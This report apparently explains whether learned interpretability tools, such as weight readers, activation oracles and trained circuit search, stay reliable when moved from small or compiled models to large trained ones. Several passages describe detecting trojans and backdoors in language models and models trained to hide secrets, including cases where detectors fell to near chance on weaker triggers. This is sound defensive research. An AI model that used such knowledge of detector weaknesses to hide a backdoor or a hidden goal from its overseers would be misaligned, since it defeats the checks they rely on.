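# Can interpretability tools trained on small models be trusted on larger ones?

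## What is a learned interpretability tool?

A learned interpretability tool is a model trained on examples to produce statements about the inside of another model, called the target model. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. This is hard for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs come out right but doesn't produce an explanation of how those numbers work together. Researchers began by analyzing such networks by hand, and increasingly they train other models to help.

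The training examples need known right answers, which exist mainly for small networks, networks built for the purpose, and easy questions. But people want to use these tools on large, ordinary networks and on questions nobody can answer yet. The tools' usefulness therefore depends largely on whether what they learned in training still holds in those cases.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes how relevant the earlier positions are and brings in a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance. The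 MLP processes each position separately. The attention heads and the MLP each add their output to the vector they receive, and the running total, called the residual stream, passes through the layers. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes the stream as a type of memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

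In symbols, let $x$ hold the vectors, one row per token. Attention head $i$ adds $A^i x W_{OV}^i$, where $A^i = \mathrm{softmax}(x W_{QK}^i x^T)$ is the table of relevances, and the MLP adds $\sigma(x W_1) W_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The matrices marked $W$ are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer and position, and it changes with the input.

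A network's weights determine what it would do on any input, including inputs nobody has tried, while its activations show what it did on one. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) gives this as a reason for reading weights, since methods that rely on activations depend on the texts someone chose to run and can miss behaviour that only a rare combination of conditions triggers.

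The individual numbers in an activation rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look instead for features, which are directions or units in activation space that they take to represent one concept. A network can represent many more features than its vectors have numbers by letting the directions overlap, so extracting the features takes work. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of vectors and rewrites each activation as a weighted combination of entries from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that these entries get their labels only later, by inspection.

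A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The standard test of a proposed circuit is activation patching, which means rerunning the model with some internal values replaced. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, illustrates it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model completes with "John". The researcher swaps a name, so that the right answer changes, and records the model's activations on this corrupted version. Then the researcher runs the original sentence again but overwrites everything outside the circuit with the corrupted values. If the answer is still "John", the circuit was enough to produce it. The score for this is faithfulness:

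$$f = 1 - \frac{KL}{KL_{\text{cut}}}$$

Here $KL$ measures how far the patched model's next-token probabilities are from the full model's, and $KL_{\text{cut}}$ is the same distance with every connection cut. A perfect match gives 1 and an empty circuit gives 0.

### From hand analysis to trained tools

To find a circuit by hand, researchers choose a behaviour, write sentences that bring it out, and remove components one after another, checking that the behaviour survives. GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and roughly 32,000 connections between them. Researchers have found circuits in it for a small number of behaviours, such as the John and Mary completion, or continuing "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year. Automated searches can now remove the components, but they have to start from scratch for each new behaviour, which is why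 Khadka calls circuit discovery "automated, but not amortised".

A learned tool shifts effort from each use to the initial training. It is trained once and then applied repeatedly. The main kinds differ in their inputs and outputs.

| Kind of tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight reader | The target's weights | A property of the target, or program code equivalent to it |
| Learned circuit search | A map of the target's components, with faithfulness scores from patched runs | A circuit |
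| Automated labeler | A neuron or feature, usually with texts that activate it | A short description in words |
| Activation reader | One or more activations, often with a question | An answer or description |

Atkinson built a simple weight reader. The targets were 60,000 copies of a small image network, each partly retrained to recognise one of a thousand classes of picture. A transformer learned to name the class from the retrained weights alone, and was right 71.3% of the time on networks held back from training. To reach that accuracy, Atkinson added shuffled versions of the networks to the training set, up to 400 for each original, because reordering the neurons in a layer along with their connections doesn't change what a network does. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes a weight reader for transformers whose weights were computed by a compiler from a written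 program. It turns the weights back into a program, and 73% of its outputs did the same thing as the source.

Khadka's learned circuit search is a policy, a network that chooses actions. It removes connections from GPT-2 small and is rewarded for leaving a small circuit, with a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. Khadka trained one policy on twelve behaviours, froze it, and applied it to other behaviours.

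Sparse autoencoders produce unnamed features faster than people can inspect them, so researchers use automated labelers. Typically, a language model receives passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a phrase meant to describe what they have in common.

Activation readers range from the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one property in an activation, to language models that take questions in plain English. The best known of these language models is the activation oracle, which is fine-tuned to answer questions about activations inserted into its input. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) developed it from earlier, narrower readers. A newer type, the natural language autoencoder, learns to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Weight readers and activation readers are both meta-models, neural networks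 whose input is another network's weights or activations. A sparse autoencoder is also trained, but this report does not count it as a learned interpretability tool because it outputs a list of numbers rather than a statement about the target.

### The case for training models to interpret models

One attraction of learned tools is speed. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide a secret. The rival methods used pipelines of up to four steps, hand-tuned for each task, while the oracle needed only the activations and a single question. Training an oracle for a model of 8 billion parameters (a parameter is one adjustable number) took about ten hours on one high-end chip. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that a weight reader trained to detect hidden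 sabotage needs only a single pass to check a new model, which suits anyone with many models to screen. Another attraction is that these tools may improve as language models did, through training on more data and more varied data.

Karvonen and colleagues concede that an oracle is a black box that gives answers without revealing the mechanism behind them. It often guesses wrong, and it was not trained to express uncertainty, so it tends to answer even when it has no grounds to. These problems matter less for a learned circuit search, because anyone can check its output by patching, whereas an activation reader's answer comes with no such check.

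A more awkward problem is that, almost by definition, a meta-model is useful only for cases that have no labels. Atkinson observes that if researchers already knew the ground truth about a property, meaning an answer they have independently of the tool, they would not need a meta-model to predict it.

### How a tool leaves its labelled cases

A learned tool can leave its training distribution when it is applied to a larger network than those it was trained on. For a weight reader, this changes the input itself, because a larger network has more weights, in matrices of different shapes. In December 2024 Atkinson noted that every paper so far had applied a medium-sized reader to a small or tiny target. Atkinson's own reader had 400 million parameters and its targets had 1.2 million, and it was unclear whether a reader could work on a target larger than itself. Testing this kind of transfer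 is expensive but conceptually simple, since researchers can plant a known property in a large network and check whether the tool finds it.

Success in interpreting an artificial network may not carry over to a naturally trained one, even when both are the same size. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI agents wrote the weights of small networks that play the video game Breakout, setting the numbers directly with no training. Two agents then translated one of these networks into Python code from its weights, without being allowed to run it, and the resulting programs matched the network even on board positions that can never occur. These were general-purpose agents, not trained interpretability tools, but the example is relevant because the network they translated was so different from a trained one. It used only 4% of its weights, with a median size of 10 and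 values as high as 1,000. A network produced by ordinary reinforcement learning used nearly all of its weights, with a median of 0.08 and nothing above 9. The agents' success is therefore weak evidence that anyone could interpret the trained network.

Model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known hidden property, come closer to the natural case. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good one should show the planted behaviour reliably, stay as capable as the model it came from, and carry no obvious, unrealistic signals in its text or its activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues used seven methods to train 61 small organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and kept the strength of each quirk roughly equal across methods. Activation oracles and three other techniques still did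 much better on some organisms than on others. Mixing the quirk into the model's ordinary training, the most realistic method, often made it harder to find. Experiments like this can establish that realism lowers the scores, but not what the scores would be on a wholly natural model.

The last kind of move is from questions with known answers to questions without them. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on questions whose answers could be checked against the text, such as whether a film review is positive or which words come next. They then asked the oracles to identify a secret that had been planted in a model, and could mark the replies because the secret was known. With a real suspect model, nobody knows the answer, so any evidence that the tool is right has to be indirect.

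For activation readers, the move at issue is usually this last one, from easy training questions to harder ones, rather than from a small model to a large one. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on activations from one base model and used it only on that model or on fine-tuned variants of it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes existing trained readers as largely limited to explaining their own model. It proposes a partial solution in which targets from several model families and sizes share one reader, but each new target still needs a newly trained adapter to convert its activations. Fine-tuning a target is a smaller change than replacing it with a different model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that a natural language autoencoder could be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions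 of its target, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest model.

Retraining a tool on the target model doesn't guarantee that it can be trusted either. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were each hiding a secret word. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding that word.

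A tool trained on labelled examples can also fail after a much smaller change than any of these. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, had teams compete to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. In a 2024 round on language models, four detectors earned a perfect score on the official test set, ranking every model with a trojan above every clean one. The triggers in that set worked more than 95% of the time, because the organisers had left out models with weaker ones. Reese and colleagues report that when evaluators ran the same detectors on twelve of the excluded models, results varied widely and at worst fell to roughly random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, a similar change lowered the median detector's score by less than 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is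 chance. But attackers choose their own triggers, and a trigger that many users encounter can do damage even if it works less than 95% of the time.

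## Where do the right answers come from, and why are there so few?

Training a network to translate another network's weights into a program takes at least tens of thousands of examples, each pairing a network with its explanation. As *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* points out, nobody can write that many explanations by hand, and generating them automatically for trained networks would require already having the translator. Researchers have six ways around this problem, each with a trade-off.

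| Source of the label | What it establishes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | The whole mechanism | Writing a program; the network looks unlike a trained one |
| Semi-synthetic network | Which components matter, on the task's own inputs | A program, plus hours of training per network |
| Circuit found by hand | A well-tested hypothesis about one behaviour | Long expert work per circuit |
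| Proxy label | What another method or model would answer | Little |
| Property planted by fine-tuning | That the model has the property, not how it works | A training run per property |
| Fact read off the input text | Something about the text | Almost nothing |

### Compiled transformers

Compiled transformers are built from programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced to describe what transformers can compute. Its instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select instruction decides, for every pair of positions, whether one can use the value at the other, and an aggregate instruction averages the values at the selected positions. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

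Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, turns such programs into weights. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line builds a table with one row per position, which marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages `is_x` over the marked positions in each row:

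$$\text{prevs} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{frac\_prevs} = \left(1,\ \tfrac12,\ \tfrac13,\ \tfrac12\right)$$

The compiled model has two layers. The attention block in the first layer does nothing because the program doesn't need it there. The first MLP implements the first line by writing a 1 into a reserved dimension of the residual stream wherever the token is "x". A single attention head in the second layer implements the other two lines. Its $W_{QK}$ matrix produces the table, and its $W_{OV}$ matrix carries the `is_x` values into a dimension reserved for the answer. The last MLP does nothing. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

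Tracr turns a program into model weights in six steps. It represents the program as a graph of operations, then lists every value each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block from a hand-designed library, and assigns the blocks to layers so that every result is computed before another operation uses it. Then it gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices. An attention head can't make a strict yes-or-no selection, so Tracr multiplies the relevance scores by 100. After the softmax, the selected positions have almost equal weights and the others have almost none.

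Researchers therefore know what every head, MLP and dimension of a compiled model does. But such a model is unrealistic in ways that could make it easier for a tool to interpret. Each variable has its own dimension, so anyone can follow the computation by looking at the residual stream, which isn't true of a trained model. Circuits in language models also often consist of components that each make one next word slightly more likely, and RASP can't express such components. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model, and they advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

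They also tried to make their models more realistic by training them to use fewer dimensions. The "x" counter shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 and performed as well as before. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's (average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a match). The compressed network had apparently switched to a different internal code for each number's place in the order, so the labels describing its insides were no longer right.

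Compiled models are scarce partly because RASP is hard to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, asked language models to write the programs. They accepted a program only if it ran, gave correct outputs on 1,000 test inputs, passed Tracr's validator, compiled, and produced a transformer that was also correct on those inputs. GPT-4-turbo, with 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts per task, succeeded on 57 of 101 tasks, mostly the easy ones. Its pass rate on the same tasks in Python was 96%. The collection has 121 programs, many written by hand, and the largest compiled transformers have 2.7 million parameters. Researchers can generate thousands of random programs and have trained decompilers on them, but Thurnherr and Scheurer note that such programs are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

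Language models have improved a lot since 2024, and the best can now write a network's weights directly, without a compiler. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, wrote each of the Breakout networks described earlier in a single reply, with no tools. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* checked that it was not recalling a known network by asking for networks that play mirrored or upside-down versions of the game, which exist nowhere else. These networks scored as well as the standard one. Astra decides what each unit should compute before setting its weights, so each network comes with an explanation, and the Python translations confirmed these explanations. Such networks could greatly increase the supply of test cases, but only for tasks that a program can solve. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Simply comparing each image with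 the average image of each digit achieved 82%, and a trained network of the same shape achieved 97%.

There is some evidence that small trained networks resemble compiled ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks and rewrote them as RASP programs. They then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough for the task. They often recovered short, readable programs from transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training.

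### Networks trained to keep a known circuit

Most weights and activations in a Tracr model are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks with more natural weights whose circuits were known just as well. They train a new transformer to imitate a Tracr model. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while the Tracr model usually has one or two, so some of the new network's heads have no role in the circuit. Before training, the researchers decide which component of the new network will correspond to each component of the Tracr model.

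Training enforces this correspondence by swapping values between inputs. Write $M_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the output of model $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ holds the value it would have had on another input, $s$. Let $H$ be the compiled model, $L$ the new one, and $\Pi(V)$ the component of $L$ assigned to $V$. An older method, interchange intervention training, minimises

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\ L_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

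In the counting example, if overwriting `is_x` with values from a different text changes the compiled model's answer, then overwriting the corresponding component must change the new model's answer in the same way. But this loss never intervenes on components outside the circuit, so they can end up computing part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues add a second term, which overwrites a component $U$ outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer $y_b$:

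$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ L_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. In networks trained without the second term, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. Each network usually took one to eight hours to train on one graphics card. In the layer they plotted, the trained weights had a distribution similar to that of an ordinarily trained network.

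This guarantee is narrower than a compiler's because it holds only for inputs from the task. A component outside the circuit may still contribute a constant amount on those inputs, and could behave differently on others. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with zeros, some components outside the circuit did affect the answer. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero replacement unreliable.

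InterpBench has 86 networks, of which 85 are based on Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit. It took 59 of its programs from TracrBench, so the two collections together hold fewer than 150 different programs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still cites collections of 121 and 86 programs when it describes RASP benchmarks. The circuits are also small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 84 of the networks and labelled every circuit component by hand. There were 163 components in all, an average of fewer than two per network.

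Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on InterpBench will also fail on the largest language models, and Thurnherr and Scheurer similarly expect any method that works on trained transformers to work on compiled ones. Both claims seem too strong because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a method might depend on something that real models have and compiled models lack. Gupta and colleagues may have found an example when they compared several automated circuit searches. ACDC, which tests connections by patching, clearly beat two methods that rely on gradients (estimates of how the output responds to small changes). The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the unusual training, so the gradient-based methods might do better on an ordinary model.

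A more ambitious approach is to put a known algorithm into a model that already handles language. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, did this with GPT-2-large, using a loss with three parts:

$$L = L_{CE} + L_{ALG} + L_{KL}$$

$L_{CE}$ rewards correct answers on the task. $L_{ALG}$ pushes a projection of the model's residual stream to match the compiled model's residual stream, layer by layer. $L_{KL}$ keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to what they were. The researchers injected three algorithms, for checking brackets, counting the letter "x" and adding whole numbers. The model was at least 95% accurate on each, and how well it predicted unrelated text barely changed. Adding noise to the projected part of the residual stream damaged performance much more than adding it in random directions, so the model uses what they injected.

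Some of the algorithms worked much better than others on unfamiliar inputs. The bracket checker scored 98.5% on strings three times as long as those in training, but accuracy was 0.9% on sums of four-digit numbers and 2.8% when counting in strings of triple length. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model probably stops representing the program's variables on inputs very different from its training data. The description "this model runs the counting program" is therefore reliable only for inputs similar to the training examples.

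*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) builds arithmetic circuits into two language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, without any training. Sah adds between about 1,100 and 2,600 dimensions to the residual stream and computes weights that make these dimensions do exact arithmetic. The models answered 99.17% and 100% of six-digit problems correctly. The purpose was reliable arithmetic, but the method also produces a known mechanism inside a modern language model. It would probably be too easy a test for interpretability tools, because the circuit has its own dimensions, while a learned circuit shares them with the model's other computations.

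### Circuits found in ordinary models

Researchers can also look for a mechanism in an existing model instead of building one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used four circuits found this way as references. The John and Mary circuit has 963 connections, the circuit for continuing a range of years has 235, and the circuit for completing Python documentation has 24. The fourth, which predicts acronyms, consists of 8 attention heads. Most circuits of this kind come from GPT-2 small.

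Right answers take a lot of work to find, and Lindner and colleagues warn that even a careful analysis can be incomplete or wrong. They give the example of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Later researchers had to revise the original account of these heads to explain the behaviour of even small models with no MLPs. Some right answers are also too well known to use in tests. Khan and colleagues left the John and Mary circuit out of their benchmark because an AI agent might remember the published answer instead of working it out.

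The evidence for a circuit usually includes its faithfulness score, and Geng and colleagues found that this score can rank the wrong candidate higher. They compared circuits of equal size by how often each gave the full model's answer on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated searches found in the language models, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search. They explain that patching changes the inputs that the remaining components receive, so a circuit can score well because it suits those altered inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96. Their own measure of behaviour also relies on patching, so it isn't a perfect standard. And when they made the candidates by editing the published circuits, the pairs that the score ranked wrongly under ordinary patching differed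 by only 1 to 4 percentage points on average in how often they agreed with the full model.

These errors matter for learned tools because faithfulness often serves as a proxy label, a training answer that comes from another interpretability method or a language model and may be wrong. Khadka's circuit search, for example, learned from faithfulness scores. Proxy labels are easy to produce. For instance, attribution methods score every component at once, using gradients to estimate how much patching each one would change the answer.

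Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether the resulting circuits describe how a model performs a task in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They used five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary completion, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this with two attribution methods, once for whole attention heads and MLPs and once for single neurons inside the MLPs.

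A circuit was meant to be consistent, with most of the same parts recurring from example to example. It was also meant to be specific, so that removing it harms performance on its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

| Result (range across the two methods) | Whole heads and MLPs | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 78.4–88.6% | 3.9–4.5% |
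| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 26.8–29.4 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were the reverse. In one model, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Li and Subramani also tried features from a sparse autoencoder on one model, and these behaved much like neurons.

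The choice of attribution method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. On a scale where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical, the two methods' whole-component circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while one method's circuits for *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56. The overlap between tasks may be real, because models may reuse the same machinery for many tasks, a possibility Li and Subramani raise. But reuse can't explain why the two methods disagreed about the same task. A model might contain two redundant circuits that both work, but then neither is the full answer.

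Circuits from a single attribution method are therefore not ground truth, and a tool trained on them would learn that method's biases along with any facts about the model. Hand-found circuits deserve more trust, because researchers have usually tested what each part does as well as scoring it. They are still hypotheses, though well supported, so a tool whose output conflicts with one of them may be right.

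### Planted properties and facts about the text

With a model organism, researchers can confirm the planted property by observing the model's behaviour, but they don't know which weights produce it.

A tool can therefore match the label for the wrong reason. In one experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, researchers trained two language models of 190 million parameters and poisoned one so that a keyword made it write gibberish. Astra read the weights without running any code and picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs. It based its choice on certain rare tokens whose vectors had been trained in one model but not in the other, and it took those tokens to be the trigger. The difference probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra never found the keyword, but it still gets a perfect score if the label records only which model is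 poisoned.

The easiest labels to get are facts about the input, like the answers to the film-review questions that Karvonen and colleagues used to train activation oracles. These labels can be completely reliable, and any text supplies them in unlimited numbers for a model of any size. But they describe the text, and the model may not use that information. Linear probes have long had this problem. If a probe can predict a property from the activations at some layer, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property there. Lindner and colleagues suggest checking such conclusions on compiled models.

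Labels taken from the input text reward a tool for recovering the text from an activation, whether or not the model uses it. In the "x" counter, a probe for the letter "x" would work perfectly on the input to the first MLP, before the model has computed `is_x`, because the residual stream already contains the token's identity. A probe for the letter "c" would work at every layer, although the program never uses that letter. When Lindner and colleagues compressed the model, training discarded that information.

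## How can labels mislead when the model changes?

A tool can learn from labels that are all correct and still be wrong about the next model. Suppose it learns to map some of a network's internals, $x$ (weights or activations), to a label, $y$. What it learns depends on which pairs of $x$ and $y$ occur in training and how often, a pattern that statisticians write as the joint distribution $p(x,y)$. There are two ways to break it down:

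$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

A distribution shift is a difference in $p(x,y)$, the joint distribution of internals $x$ and labels $y$, between the cases a tool learned from and the cases people use it on. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which part of this distribution changes: $p(x)$, how common each kind of internals is; $p(y)$, how common each label is; $p(y\mid x)$, the chance that a given label is correct for given internals; or $p(x\mid y)$, what the internals with a given label look like.

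### Four kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input stays the same. This happens when a decompiler trained on transformers compiled by Tracr is applied to an ordinarily trained network. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, whereas *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* describes trained weights as dense and unstructured. Features also overlap in trained networks, so a single neuron often helps represent several concepts, which *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) calls superposition. A trained network might therefore run the same program as a compiled one, and so have the same correct label, even though its weights look unlike any in the decompiler's training set.

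A model's size can also change the inputs to a labelling tool. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured how strongly attention heads focus on the previous token in models of 14 million to 410 million parameters. In larger models, this focus appeared earlier in training and reached a higher peak. A cut-off for labelling these heads that was learned from the smallest models might therefore be wrong for the largest.

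In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change, but the internals that go with each label stay the same. For example, a test set for trojan detectors might contain as many sabotaged models as clean ones, while sabotage is rare among the models people download.

In concept shift, the correct label for the same internals changes. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets and found attention heads that tracked whether the brackets were properly nested. Models with such heads usually applied a nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. But disabling the heads showed that some types of head had been suppressing that rule. A tool that had learned to label this attention pattern "supports the nesting rule" would be wrong about those heads. A label can also depend on the texts used to produce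 it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neurons in one language model that seemed to encode a single simple concept on one dataset and a different one on another.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift because nothing in the original training data reveals the change, so the learner needs new information, such as new labelled examples. Sometimes researchers don't know whether a label still applies. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had strong experimental evidence that induction heads account for most of the ability of small, attention-only models to pick up a pattern from their prompt, but its evidence for large models with MLPs was mainly correlational.

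Finally, the right label may be missing from the tool's vocabulary. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) points out that the usual list of shifts omits this case. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) defines it formally as training labels that run from 0 to $K-1$ and a class $K$ that appears only in the test data. The Tracr decompiler builds each line of its output from five functions and fixed lists of smaller operations, so it describes every network in those terms. Mistakes are especially likely when the missing category resembles a listed one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads as distinct from, but correlated with, function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task in the prompt. A tool with a label only for induction heads would probably apply it to some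 function vector heads.

Huang and colleagues' decompiler searches for a program instead of being trained to produce one, and it has two safeguards. It can keep an arbitrary matrix in the program where nothing in its library fits, and it counts a program as faithful only if it matches the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. Decompilation failed on networks that couldn't handle inputs longer than those in training, possibly because their mechanisms don't resemble short programs. A trained decompiler without such a check would have returned a program for those networks too.

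### When the property is rare

Label shift can do a lot of damage even when a detector works exactly as it did in testing. Take a detector that catches 95% of bad models and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. If a share $\pi$ of all models is bad, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 10,000 models, this works out as follows:

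| | Half are bad | One in a hundred is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models that raise an alarm | 4,750 | 95 |
| Good models that raise an alarm | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 95% | 16% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 95% | 95% |

Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because it is the same in both columns. When bad models are rare, the detector is still useful for screening, since only 5 of the 9,410 models it passes are bad. But most of its alarms are false, so an alarm isn't proof that a model is bad. For 95% of alarms to be right at this base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%.

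Under pure label shift, a method from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) can find the new base rate $\pi$ without any new labels. Suppose a tool raises an alarm on 95% of bad models and 5% of good ones. If it raises an alarm on a share $a$ of the new models, then $a = 0.95\pi + 0.05(1-\pi)$, so $\pi = (a - 0.05)/0.90$. For example, if it raises an alarm on 5.9% of the new models, 1% of them are bad.

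This assumes that bad models outside the test set look like the bad models in it. Suppose instead that the shift is in the inputs, so that models with and without an alarm are as likely to be bad as they were in a test set where half the models were bad. Then 95% of models with an alarm are bad, and so are 5% of those without one. With the same alarm rate of 5.9%, about 10% of all the models are now bad rather than 1%, and 95% of the alarms are right rather than 16%.

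In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) give a similar example, in which the two kinds of shift also lead to different error rates. They prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Their own method finds the confidence level below which the share of labelled examples equals the known error rate, then uses the share of new examples below that level as the estimated error rate. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods, but they stress that it too must fail on some shifts.

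### What the theory guarantees

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard guarantee for a classifier that moves to new data. They call the labelled training cases the source domain, $S$, and the cases where people will use the classifier the target domain, $T$. (A tool's target model can belong to either.) Labels are yes or no, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of rules that training could produce. For every rule $h$ in the class,

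$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the target error, the share of target cases that $h$ gets wrong. The source error, $\varepsilon_S(h)$, is the share of source cases that $h$ gets wrong, and researchers can measure it on labelled examples they held back from training.

The middle term measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains. Any two rules from the class disagree with each other at some rate in each domain. The divergence $d$ is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of rules. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate it, because it doesn't depend on the right answers, and the sampling error shrinks with more examples. In practice, researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, since the better the classifier does, the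 larger the divergence.

The bound is useless when half the divergence reaches its maximum of 1, because no error rate exceeds 1. Learned interpretability tools are often close to this limit. Counting zeros would separate compiled networks from trained ones almost perfectly, and matrix shapes would separate small networks from large ones. If the class of rules can express these distinctions, the theorem provides no guarantee. The tool may still work, since the bound covers the worst case.

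The last term is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class achieves on both domains:

$$\lambda = \min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

The proof shows why the bound includes $\lambda$. Let $h^*$ be the rule with the lowest combined error on source and target cases. On target cases, the error of $h$ is at most the error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on source cases plus half the divergence. On source cases, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the errors of $h^*$ on source and target cases.

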